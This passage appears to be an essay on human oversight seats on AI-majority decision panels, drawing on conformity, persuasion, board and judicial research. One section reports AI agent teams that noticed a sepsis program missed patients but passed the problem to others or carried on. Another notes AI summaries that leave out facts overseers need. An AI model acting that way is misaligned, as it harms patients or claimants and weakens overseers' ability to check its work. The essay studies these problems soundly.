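These participants also had the final say, so anyone who kept a correct answer made a correct decision without having to speak up or win anyone's vote. A caseworker who keeps her doubt about the payslip still has to raise it and persuade several AI members. The percentages are therefore some evidence of whether she would keep her doubt, but not of whether she could get the refusal stopped. Following the advisers was not foolish either, since they were right more often than the participants.

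Larger panels did not have a consistently stronger effect. People who faced five unanimous advisers kept a correct answer in 20% of cases on the income task, 58% on reoffending and 44% on dating. Overall, these rates were no lower than with three advisers. One dissenter among five helped less reliably than one among three, and on the reoffending task people kept a correct answer less often with a dissenter (50%) than without one (58%). Across all cases, the number of advisers made no significant difference to most measures of how much people relied on them. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone made no significant difference to any of these measures.

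Participants reported little pressure from the AI, and their average ratings of how pushy it felt ranged from 1.0 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. If an agency asks its caseworkers whether the AI members pressure them, the caseworkers could therefore say no even while they are abandoning correct answers.

### Evidence or social pressure

People may go along with several AI systems because they think the systems are probably right, or because they are uncomfortable disagreeing alone. The remedy depends on the reason. A caseworker who defers to seven AI members because their agreement seems like strong evidence needs to know how often the systems make the same errors, while one who is uncomfortable disagreeing alone needs an ally.

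Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, kept the arguments the same and changed only how many AI agents delivered them. Their 94 participants discussed two social questions, one of them whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five agents. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved the participant's opinion about half a point towards theirs on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it slightly the other way. Five agents did not move opinions further than three did.

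In written answers, 3% of participants who talked to one agent said they felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% who talked to three and 20% who talked to five. One person who talked to five compared them to a high-school clique. But participants did not report learning significantly more about the truth from larger groups. Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as sharing one source, so they treat agreement among the agents as repetition. That would be a sensible reaction to seven copies of one model. On one of the two topics, however, the number of agents made no difference to participants' opinions.

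Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did treat agreement as evidence. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct" when the AI advisers repeatedly contradicted the participant's view. The difference may be due to the questions, since the one about income has a right answer and the one about self-driving cars is a matter of opinion. The payslip question is more like the one about income, so a caseworker may well read too much into seven matching votes.

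Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). A team led by Brandstetter repeated Asch's experiment with robots in place of the actors and found no significant conformity, but a team led by Salomons did find it using a different set-up. In another study, children tended to follow a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

The reasons an AI system gives may matter more than how many systems there are. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) gave 165 people in Moscow moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same unusual answers. Others heard those answers from a single synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the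 six actors, 1.56 with the AI voice, and 1.23 with the AI voice when it added a sentence or two of reasons. One AI voice that gave brief reasons was therefore nearly as influential as six people.

If a short ethical justification can change what people think about sacrificing a life, it can probably also change what a new caseworker thinks about saving money at a claimant's expense. This could make caseworkers less reliable at checking the panel's aims, the task they seemed best suited for.

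### Persuasion by volume

The AI members on the panel could give far longer reasons than that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement with a political position by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further.

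The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to send about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

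Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit in, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought a persuader was making things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

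The effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a follow-up that typically lasted 10 months. This doesn't help a claimant, because the panel votes on the same day. Talking to an AI system also affected what people did. People gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to one than after an unrelated chat, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

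Each conversation had only one AI system in it, and the researchers had told it to persuade. An AI member instructed to decide appeals correctly may not argue the same way. The caseworkers can also check claims against a file, which the people in these conversations did not have. And persuasion is sometimes useful, for example when an AI member talks the caseworker out of an objection based on a misread payslip.

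Even so, the length of the replies could overwhelm her. If each of the seven AI members writes one reply of 294 words, she has about 2,060 words to read, which at 240 words a minute takes almost nine of her twenty minutes, before she opens any documents. A limit of 50 words per reply would cut this to about a minute and a half. The agency could let her ask for more detail on any point, so that she would not miss a good argument because of the limit.

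### Whether the AI members give way

The caseworkers' chances depend just as much on how the AI members respond to an objection. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted Centola and colleagues' naming game, replacing the people with copies of a language model. Groups of 24 or 48 copies settled on one of two letters as a name. The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter.

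In the human version of this game, the tipping point was about 25%. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and the letter. The copies of each model tended to drift towards one of the two letters, even when a copy on its own showed no preference. A small minority could therefore win if it pushed the letter the group already favoured, but it had to be much larger to win with the other. Copies of Llama 3.1 dropped their less favoured letter without any committed minority.

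If AI members on a panel behave like this, adding a third or fourth human may matter less than what the model already prefers. Two caseworkers who object that the panel trusts databases too much might fail for years, while one who asks for a check the model already favours might succeed at once. The comparison is loose, because the committed agents in these experiments were also AI systems, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the agents were choosing letters, which can't be wrong in the way a panel's decision can.

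Models can also defer to one another when they should not. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one agent answered questions alongside six others. In one version of the test, Llama 3 went along with the others 69.9% of the time when all six agreed, and 32.6% of the time when only three did. The drop was especially large when the number in agreement fell from six to five.

This gives the caseworker influence that a vote count would miss. Suppose one AI member has also spotted the wrong date of birth but is about to side with the other six. If she objects first, her support could be enough for it to dissent too, which would make two votes, or three with her human colleague. This can't happen if the AI members are identical copies that all missed the date. A model that switches sides this readily might also do so when she is wrong.

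In the shape experiment, by contrast, the AI agents changed their descriptions less than the humans did over the 40 rounds. Chen and colleagues could alter this with a few lines of instructions. In groups with eight agents, they compared the agents' influence on ideas with their influence on wording. The ratio was 0.60 when the agents had no special instructions, 1.30 when they were told to keep their own style, and 0.34 when they were told to imitate their partners. Agents told to keep their own style also left the group less united.

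Each version again had only one group, but the result fits how people normally use language models, by telling them how to behave. Whoever writes the AI members' instructions can therefore decide how open those members are to persuasion. A benefits agency could obey a law requiring two human seats and still tell the seven AI members to keep their position unless shown documentary proof. The caseworkers would keep their votes, but the "change" step would become much harder, and an outsider could learn why only by reading the instructions.

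A label might have a similar effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests models against seven peers that all give the same wrong answer, with and without labels identifying them, and describes the models' conformity as dependent on the peers' identity. If the AI members trust other AI systems more than people, the caseworker would do better to have her objection presented without her name.

### Who checks when everyone has a part

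So far, each AI member has read the whole file and voted. An agency might instead divide the work, with one AI member reading the payslip, another applying the benefit rules and a third searching earlier rulings. All three could do their parts well without considering whether the payslip belonged to the right woman.

Research on emergencies has found that a bystander is less likely to help if other people are present who might do it instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it among AI agents. They gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

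One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss in order to save money.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a detection rate for sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents saw the harm but said that another agent should deal with it, or carried on without comment. In a statistical analysis of all five models, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and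 single agents. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

They then tried several remedies. In one, the manager named one of the eight programmers as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. In another, the manager also wrote a document setting out what a safe program had to do. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team.

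| Model | Single agent | Team with a safety lead | Team with a safety lead and a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +11 |

The safety lead made a large difference for the three models whose teams had done much worse than a single agent, although with Opus 4.7 it closed only part of the gap. Other remedies that sound just as reasonable did not work reliably, including having reviewers approve each part, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, and telling programmers to report any concern to the manager.

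A second job was to write a program that recommends news articles. The teams again let through more misinformation than single agents, but by smaller margins. Averaged over the five models, naming a safety lead improved the team's score by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Adding the document brought the improvement to 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on this job. Naming a lead is therefore promising but can't be depended on.

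The sepsis score is also limited because it gives a catch rate without a false objection rate. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the task so that safety and savings conflict, and a safety lead might raise the score simply by treating more people. That may be the right choice when a missed case is fatal.

The teams included no humans, but the results suggest that it could help to make one of the caseworkers responsible for every appeal as a whole, so that she has to consider whether anyone has confirmed the claimant's identity or telephoned the employer. The agency would need to check that the AI members did not then leave more of this work to her. She would also need more access and authority than she has now, since the safety leads could run the entire program and rewrite any part of it, while she has a summary and one vote in nine.

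The leads had no special expertise or independence. Each was a copy of the same model as its teammates, so an agency could give the role to an AI member and get much of the benefit without a human. A caseworker would be the better choice only if she were likely to notice something all the copies would miss.

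## Powers and information that let a small minority count

A caseworker who is responsible for every appeal as a whole still has to find the faults and get them corrected. More information would help her find them and more power would help her get them corrected, but neither is much use alone. If she has a veto but only a summary to read, she will be guessing when to use it. Without more power, she could find the wrong date of birth in the full file and still be outvoted seven to two.

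### Facts that only one member knows

On the benefits panel, only one member knows the date of birth on the payslip. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested what groups do with such facts. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each.

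When all four students in a group read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each student read all of that candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each student had a different pair, so together they knew all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the researchers had warned the students that others might have different information.

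Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to remember to mention it. If each of nine members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all nine know comes up 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that favour the choice they already prefer. All seven groups that succeeded with scattered information happened to start with at least two members who preferred the best candidate.

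In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations did a similar task in groups of three. In a trial run, all eight board members who saw all the facts picked the best candidate, but only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision did. Half of those groups used a procedure meant to improve discussion, such as assigning one member to speak for each candidate. These groups felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, but 3 of the 21 chose correctly, compared with 5 of the 21 groups without a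 procedure.

Mentioning facts scattered among members helps a group decide well. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that the amount of this information a group discussed was the only part of the discussion that affected the quality of its decision. But people may hear a new fact and still not change their minds. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants who formed a view from partial information and then read a discussion containing all the facts still hardly ever found the best answer.

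Most of these groups worked from memory, whereas AI members can keep the whole file in view. The agency can also copy AI members, which it can't do with people. Once the caseworker has added the payslip to the file, the agency can start seven fresh copies that have never seen the case and have no first opinion to defend. That might work better than asking the original seven to reconsider, although none of these experiments tested it. The new copies would have to read the payslip itself, because a summary by the original seven could repeat their mistake.

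### The cost of finding out

The caseworker found the wrong date by opening an original document, which took some of her twenty minutes. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines how much the difficulty of getting information matters for outside directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related stock-exchange rules forced some American companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Because the rules caused the change, Duchin and colleagues could largely avoid the usual problem that struggling companies may choose different directors from successful ones. They judged how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed, and how much the analysts disagreed.

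When outsiders joined the board, performance improved if information about the company was easy to get and got worse if it was hard to get. Disagreement among analysts' forecasts is an indirect measure of that difficulty, since analysts may also disagree because a company's future is uncertain even to its managers. Still, the result suggests that putting badly informed people on a board can do harm.

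On the benefits panel, the AI members might write the summary, choose the options and set the deadline. They would then control how hard it is for the caseworkers, who are supposed to check them, to find anything out. This can happen even if the AI members don't intend to deceive anyone. For example, the summary "payroll match confirmed" is short and clear, but it omits the date of birth because no AI member noticed that it mattered.

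The agency could link each claim in the summary to the document behind it, so that she can open the payslip herself. It could also let her add an option to the vote, such as calling the employer, and postpone a vote once, for a week. A right to postpone it forever would amount to a veto. The agency should make these changes before it adds more humans, who would otherwise be as poorly informed as she is.

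### Vetoes and delays

There is little direct evidence on vetoes in the hands of junior members. The Florida juries come closest, but jurors are equal in rank.

A veto can only stop a decision, so the caseworker could block the refusal but could not order anyone to phone the employer. She could also misuse the veto by blocking sound refusals until the panel gave way on something else.

An AI majority could reword a vetoed refusal and resubmit it within seconds. If each new version went to a different caseworker with an independent 30% chance of stopping it, three caseworkers in a row would stop it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). A veto should therefore cover every later version of the same decision until somebody has answered the objection.

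A power to delay is weaker but less risky. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent. The delay can make the Commons reconsider and give the public time to notice. On the benefits panel, a two-week delay would be long enough to contact an employer. If nobody used the time to gather new information, the seven AI members would probably vote the same way again.

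### A vote that the majority needs

Requiring at least one human vote for every refusal still lets the AI members ignore one of the two caseworkers. If the voting record shows that the same caseworker supplies the human vote nearly every time her colleague objects, the rule no longer limits the AI members much.

Absences are another problem. If both caseworkers are ill, every refusal has to wait, so the agency will want substitutes quickly, and whoever picks them controls the vote.

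In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives the audit committee entirely to independent directors, rather than requiring an outsider's vote on everything the board does. The benefits panel could similarly let its human members alone decide whether anyone has confirmed that the evidence concerns the right person, and leave the rest of the appeal to all nine members. The AI members could not outvote the humans on that question, and the humans would gain no extra power over questions they understand less well.

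### Written dissents

A written dissent may change how the majority behaves even though it doesn't change any votes. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) tested this on three-judge panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned, judges were supposed to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. They sometimes had political reasons not to, for instance when Republican appointees reviewed a regulation that an industry opposed.

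Cross and Tiller studied cases from 1991 to 1995 in which the doctrine seemed to conflict with the majority's politics. When presidents of one party had appointed all three judges, the panel followed the doctrine in 7 of 21 cases (33%). When a president of the other party had appointed one of the judges, the panel followed it in 47 of 76 cases (62%), although the majority could have outvoted that judge every time.

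Cross and Tiller call the outnumbered judge a whistleblower, who can expose the majority to review by a higher court. But they doubt that fear of being overturned explains much of the result. The Supreme Court heard few such cases and leaned conservative, so Republican majorities had little to fear from it, yet they often accepted liberal interpretations. Cross and Tiller think the third judge may have made the others realise they were bending the doctrine. The 62% does not measure how often the third judge caught a wrong decision, because accepting an agency's interpretation was not always right.

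A later study, *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Kastellec 2011), gives some support to both explanations. It analysed 2,100 cases from a period when the Supreme Court was conservative. In regions where Republican appointees also dominated the full appeals court, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 67% of the time when they sat with two other Democratic appointees. With one Republican appointee on the panel, that fell to 48%.

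Republican majorities in the same regions voted for the liberal side 27% of the time on their own and 34% of the time with a Democrat present. That Democrat had no support from the courts above, so the shift suggests that an outnumbered judge can have some influence even without that support. But where Democrats dominated the full appeals court, adding a Democrat to a Republican panel made no detectable difference, which neither explanation predicts.

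The legal scholar Pauline Kim rejected the whistleblower theory. Linkous and Tiller reply in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that she overlooked how doctrine affects the judges' discussions as well as their tactics.

Since 2004, China's market regulator has required listed companies to disclose every dissent by a director, according to *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards*. Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied the votes of independent directors from 2004 to 2012. Directors with more reason to care about their careers dissented more often, and dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be sanctioned. Dissent improved how companies were run mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it, so a dissent that nobody outside the agency can read might achieve little.

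*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* is less encouraging. It reports that share prices fell when independent directors issued negative opinions, and that significant turnover followed among those directors. A caseworker on probation would want to know whether objecting could affect their job.

Fear of punishment can also encourage dissent. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors were more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their network for negligence. Some of those votes may have protected the director more than the company.

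Dissents are most informative when they are rare, according to the formal model in *Whistleblowing in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014). In that model, beyond a certain point, more dissents make the majority less obedient. Larsen and Devins (2026) compare writing a separate opinion to asking for more homework, and worry that some judges do it to show loyalty to a political side.

The caseworkers have no time for extra preparation, but a short form naming the doubtful fact and the document that casts doubt on it would be enough. The agency could then require the AI members to answer in writing before the refusal takes effect. AI members may not fear embarrassment or reversal as judges do, but having to explain a doubtful date of birth could still make them notice it.

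### Appeals to an outside body

A dissent is more useful if it automatically reaches someone who can overturn the decision. An outside body would not have to read every refusal, because the caseworkers would flag the doubtful ones.

In American appeals courts, all the active judges of a region can vote to rehear a case that three of them have decided, but they do so in only about 1% of cases. *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2016) examined which dissents persuade them to rehear a case. The chance of a rehearing was 17% when the dissenter's politics were close to the majority's and 3% when they were far apart, presumably because a judge who usually agrees with her colleagues is more believable when she objects.

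The effect of a dissent also depended on the reviewers' own views. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the full court's politics were far from the panel's, and by about 3 points when they were close. If the reviewer of a benefits appeal relies on the same model as the AI members, the caseworker's dissent may have just as little effect. She may also hold back sound objections so that the reviewer will take her next one seriously.

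Appeals can make the original decisions worse. In a formal model by Hubert, a judge with no personal bias may still favour litigants with more resources if she dislikes being overturned and the loser decides whether to appeal. She may also put less effort into getting cases right. The agency could reduce the imbalance by letting a caseworker appeal for a claimant who has no lawyer. Caseworkers might still check less carefully because they know someone else will review the case.

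### Independent staff

Staff can look for facts that the caseworkers have no time to find. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets audit committees hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The caseworkers might have an investigator who phones employers, and an AI assistant from a supplier with no part in the panel. The worker directors at British Steel came to rely on management's view, which shows why such help could matter. There is little evidence on how many bad decisions it would stop.

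Staff could also find faults that no panel member had noticed. For example, an investigator could pick 50 refusals at random each month and check them from scratch. If 10% of all refusals are wrong, each sample has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one wrong refusal. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 64%, so a pattern might take several months to appear.

The staff need to be independent of those they check. An investigator whose promotion depends on the panel's managers has the same reasons to keep quiet as the caseworkers do. An assistant that runs on the AI members' model may repeat their mistakes. If the caseworkers approve whatever the investigator recommends, the real overseer is the investigator, a position that isn't in the law.

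### Appointment and removal

The agency can weaken all of these powers if it chooses who holds them and can dismiss anyone who uses them. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley rules partly by replacing insiders with outside directors who had social ties to management. These boards met the requirement for outsiders, but the new directors may have been reluctant to challenge people they knew.

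Some companies also reclassified directors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). The article's main results suggest that many boards suited their companies before the rules, but it describes some of the later changes as cosmetic and warns that a chief executive can find ways to weaken them.

Chinese companies have had similar trouble. According to China Justice Observer's *China Reforms Independent Director System of Listed Companies* (2023), independent directors there often lack independence from management, or the ability or power to supervise it. Qiu's *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* (2023) describes new rules, introduced after a financial scandal and a series of resignations, on how companies select and manage these directors.

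For the benefits panel, an ombudsman or a court could appoint the caseworkers for one fixed term and remove them only for misconduct. The caseworkers would then have no reason to please the agency in the hope of staying on. But Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that people may dissent more when it could help their careers, so it might help to let future employers see which objections turned out to be right.

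An outside appointer can also choose badly, as the record of Gothenburg's party-nominated lay judges suggests. The appointer would need to test whether candidates are independent and whether they can find faults in a file.

### Whether a weaker judge makes a strong panel worse

If the caseworkers gain enough power to stop bad decisions, they will also stop some good ones. Suppose the AI members reach the right result in 95% of appeals, a caseworker alone would do so in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 23% of appeals. Only the caseworker is right in 4% of all appeals (0.80 × 0.05), and only the AI members are right in 19% (0.95 × 0.20). If the caseworker's view always prevailed, the panel's accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%.

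Experiments on people working with AI give this objection some support. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI.

Those AI systems are now old, and their successors outperform people at many more tasks, so the same ways of working together might now do more harm. In the trial with written medical cases described earlier, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who had access to it.

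Other ways of combining judgments work better. In 2025, a team led by Nikolas Zöller used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. No member could overrule another. The objection therefore applies more strongly to giving the less accurate member the final say than to including her judgment.

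Her average accuracy is also a poor guide to how often her vetoes would be right. She might judge only 80% of appeals correctly but be right nearly every time she bases an objection on a document. The agency would need to measure her catch rate and her false objection rate to find out.

### When a veto is worth having

Suppose the AI members vote for 1,000 refusals, 20 of which are wrong. A caseworker with a veto and a 30% catch rate stops 6 of the 20. If her false objection rate is 5%, she also blocks 49 of the 980 correct refusals. The veto is worth having only if

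6 × cost of a bad decision > 49 × cost of a blocked good one

A bad decision must therefore do more than about eight times as much harm as a blocked good one (49 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.2). If blocking a correct refusal costs the agency £6,000 in benefit it should not have paid, a wrong refusal would have to do more than £49,000 of harm. Losing £6,000 of rent money could do that much harm to a family that ends up homeless, but probably not to the average claimant.

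Doubling her catch rate or halving her false objection rate would lower the ratio to about four. If her rates stayed the same but the AI members improved until only 5 in 1,000 refusals were wrong, the ratio would rise to about 33.

Now suppose her objection only delays a refusal for two weeks while an outside reviewer checks it. The reviewer stops 5 of the 6 bad refusals but also mistakenly stops 5 of the 49 good ones. Two weeks of benefit cost about £230, so delaying the other 44 good refusals costs about £10,000, and blocking the 5 costs £30,000. The delay is worthwhile if each bad refusal does more than about £8,000 of harm, or £9,000 if each of the 55 reviews costs £100.

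The agency could instead keep the full veto but limit it to the 100 refusals most likely to leave somebody homeless. If 2 of these are wrong and her rates stay the same, the ratio is still about eight. But the harm at stake is greater, and preventing a family's eviction may well be worth £49,000. She would also have ten times as long for each case. The last row of the table shows the result if this raises her catch rate to 60% and cuts her false objection rate to 2%.

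| Power | Bad refusals stopped | Good refusals blocked | A bad refusal must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on all 1,000 refusals | 6 | 49 | 8.2 times a blocked good one |
| Two-week delay and outside review | 5 | 5, with 44 more delayed | 1.3 times, before the cost of reviews |
| Veto on the 100 gravest, same rates | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 times |
| Veto on the 100 gravest, more time for each | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 times |

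The narrower veto leaves 18 of the 20 bad refusals to some other safeguard. It also depends on a sensible definition of "grave". A case should not count as grave just because the claim is large, since wrongly blocking the refusal of a large claim also costs more. If the AI members decide which cases are grave, they decide when a human may stop them. The law could avoid this by giving the caseworkers a veto over any refusal that would put a tenant more than a month behind on the rent.

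## When the seat only lends legitimacy

A narrow veto, an outside review or a fixed term would cost the benefits agency money or freedom. Two seats with none of these cost it little, and it can still announce that humans sit on the panel. Critics of required seats expect many institutions to stop there, and think that such a seat can be worse than none. Their argument has four premises:

1. The human member rarely changes a decision.
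2. Outsiders trust the panel more because a human sits on it.
3. That trust displaces safeguards that would work better.
4. When something goes wrong, the human member takes the blame.

A human seat that changed nothing and reassured nobody would only waste a salary. The argument that a seat does harm by lending legitimacy therefore depends on the claims about trust, safeguards and blame.

### How often the human changes a decision

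The record so far is mixed. Lay judges in Gothenburg changed verdicts, while lay assessors in Germany may seldom prevail over the professional judge. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms, and found little evidence that people could provide the oversight required.

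In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mainly to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Green mentions a more encouraging evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

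Most of these people could make the final decision themselves. The caseworkers on the benefits panel can't, so they would probably stop fewer faults even if they noticed as many.

### Why a human presence reassures people

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organisation might keep a seat that has no influence on decisions. They argue that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival in return. To protect these gains, an organisation may separate the structure from its daily work. The benefits agency could list two human members in its annual report and let the seven AI members decide appeals as before.

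This theory is about organisations in general, but experiments support the idea that a human presence raises trust. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed each participant 30 short descriptions of government decisions, from repairing potholes to granting parole. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The increase was largest for decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare, where a false sense of safety could do the most harm.

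People may be hoping that a human seat adds moral judgment more than a second calculation. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found in *Capable but Amoral* that participants in an experiment on ethical decisions considered human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than AI systems.

Other results suggest that people don't always need a human involved to accept a decision, and that having one may not be enough. Horvath, James and colleagues tested reactions to different ways of processing permit applications in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. Human input raised acceptance and perceived fairness, but Horvath said that people would do without heavy human supervision if the technology worked, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. *A Methodological Framework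 and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses evidence that human oversight alone may not make decisions seem fairer, and stresses that people also need a way to contest them.

Giving reasons can lend a decision much of the legitimacy that a human seat does. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Participants generally rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones, but the gap largely disappeared when the decision came with reasons specific to the person's case.

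These experiments measured reactions to imagined decisions, and none described a human whom seven AI systems could outvote. People who read that a human was involved may have pictured someone who could block the decision. The agency could test this by sending some participants a letter saying that "a panel with human members" had reviewed the appeal, and others the same letter with a sentence adding that both humans had voted against the refusal and lost. If trust was much lower in the second group, the first group's additional trust would have rested on a false belief that the caseworkers could block a refusal.

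### What the seat may displace

The harm to claimants depends on what the agency would have done without the seats. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong and the caseworkers stop 3 of them. If the legislature cancels an independent check because the caseworkers are there, and that check would have stopped 8, then 5 more wrong refusals go through.

Green's example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and must be accurate if it does. He thinks the court should have examined the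 algorithm's quality more closely instead of trusting judges to make up for its flaws.

Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service called it only a second opinion for a human adviser. The adviser's presence made it easier to defend the algorithm without improving it.

The law can also directly encourage displacement, because an organisation may add a nominal human to avoid the data-protection rules on solely automated decisions.

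An agency that mainly wants public acceptance has another reason to prefer a human seat. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) found that notices and impact statements generally did not make companies' algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. An impact statement may uncover a fault that two hurried caseworkers would miss, but it would do less for the agency's reputation than a human seat would.

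These examples show that displacement is possible and that agencies have reasons for it, but not how often it happens, because nobody can observe what the Wisconsin court or the Austrian service would have done if no human had been involved. Finding out would require comparing similar agencies with and without required seats, and recording which other safeguards each one kept.

### Who takes the blame

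Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. In her account, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. The press blamed human error. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic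 braking was off.

Elish does not deny that the operators and the safety driver made mistakes, but she argues that attention shifted to them and away from designers and managers. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry.

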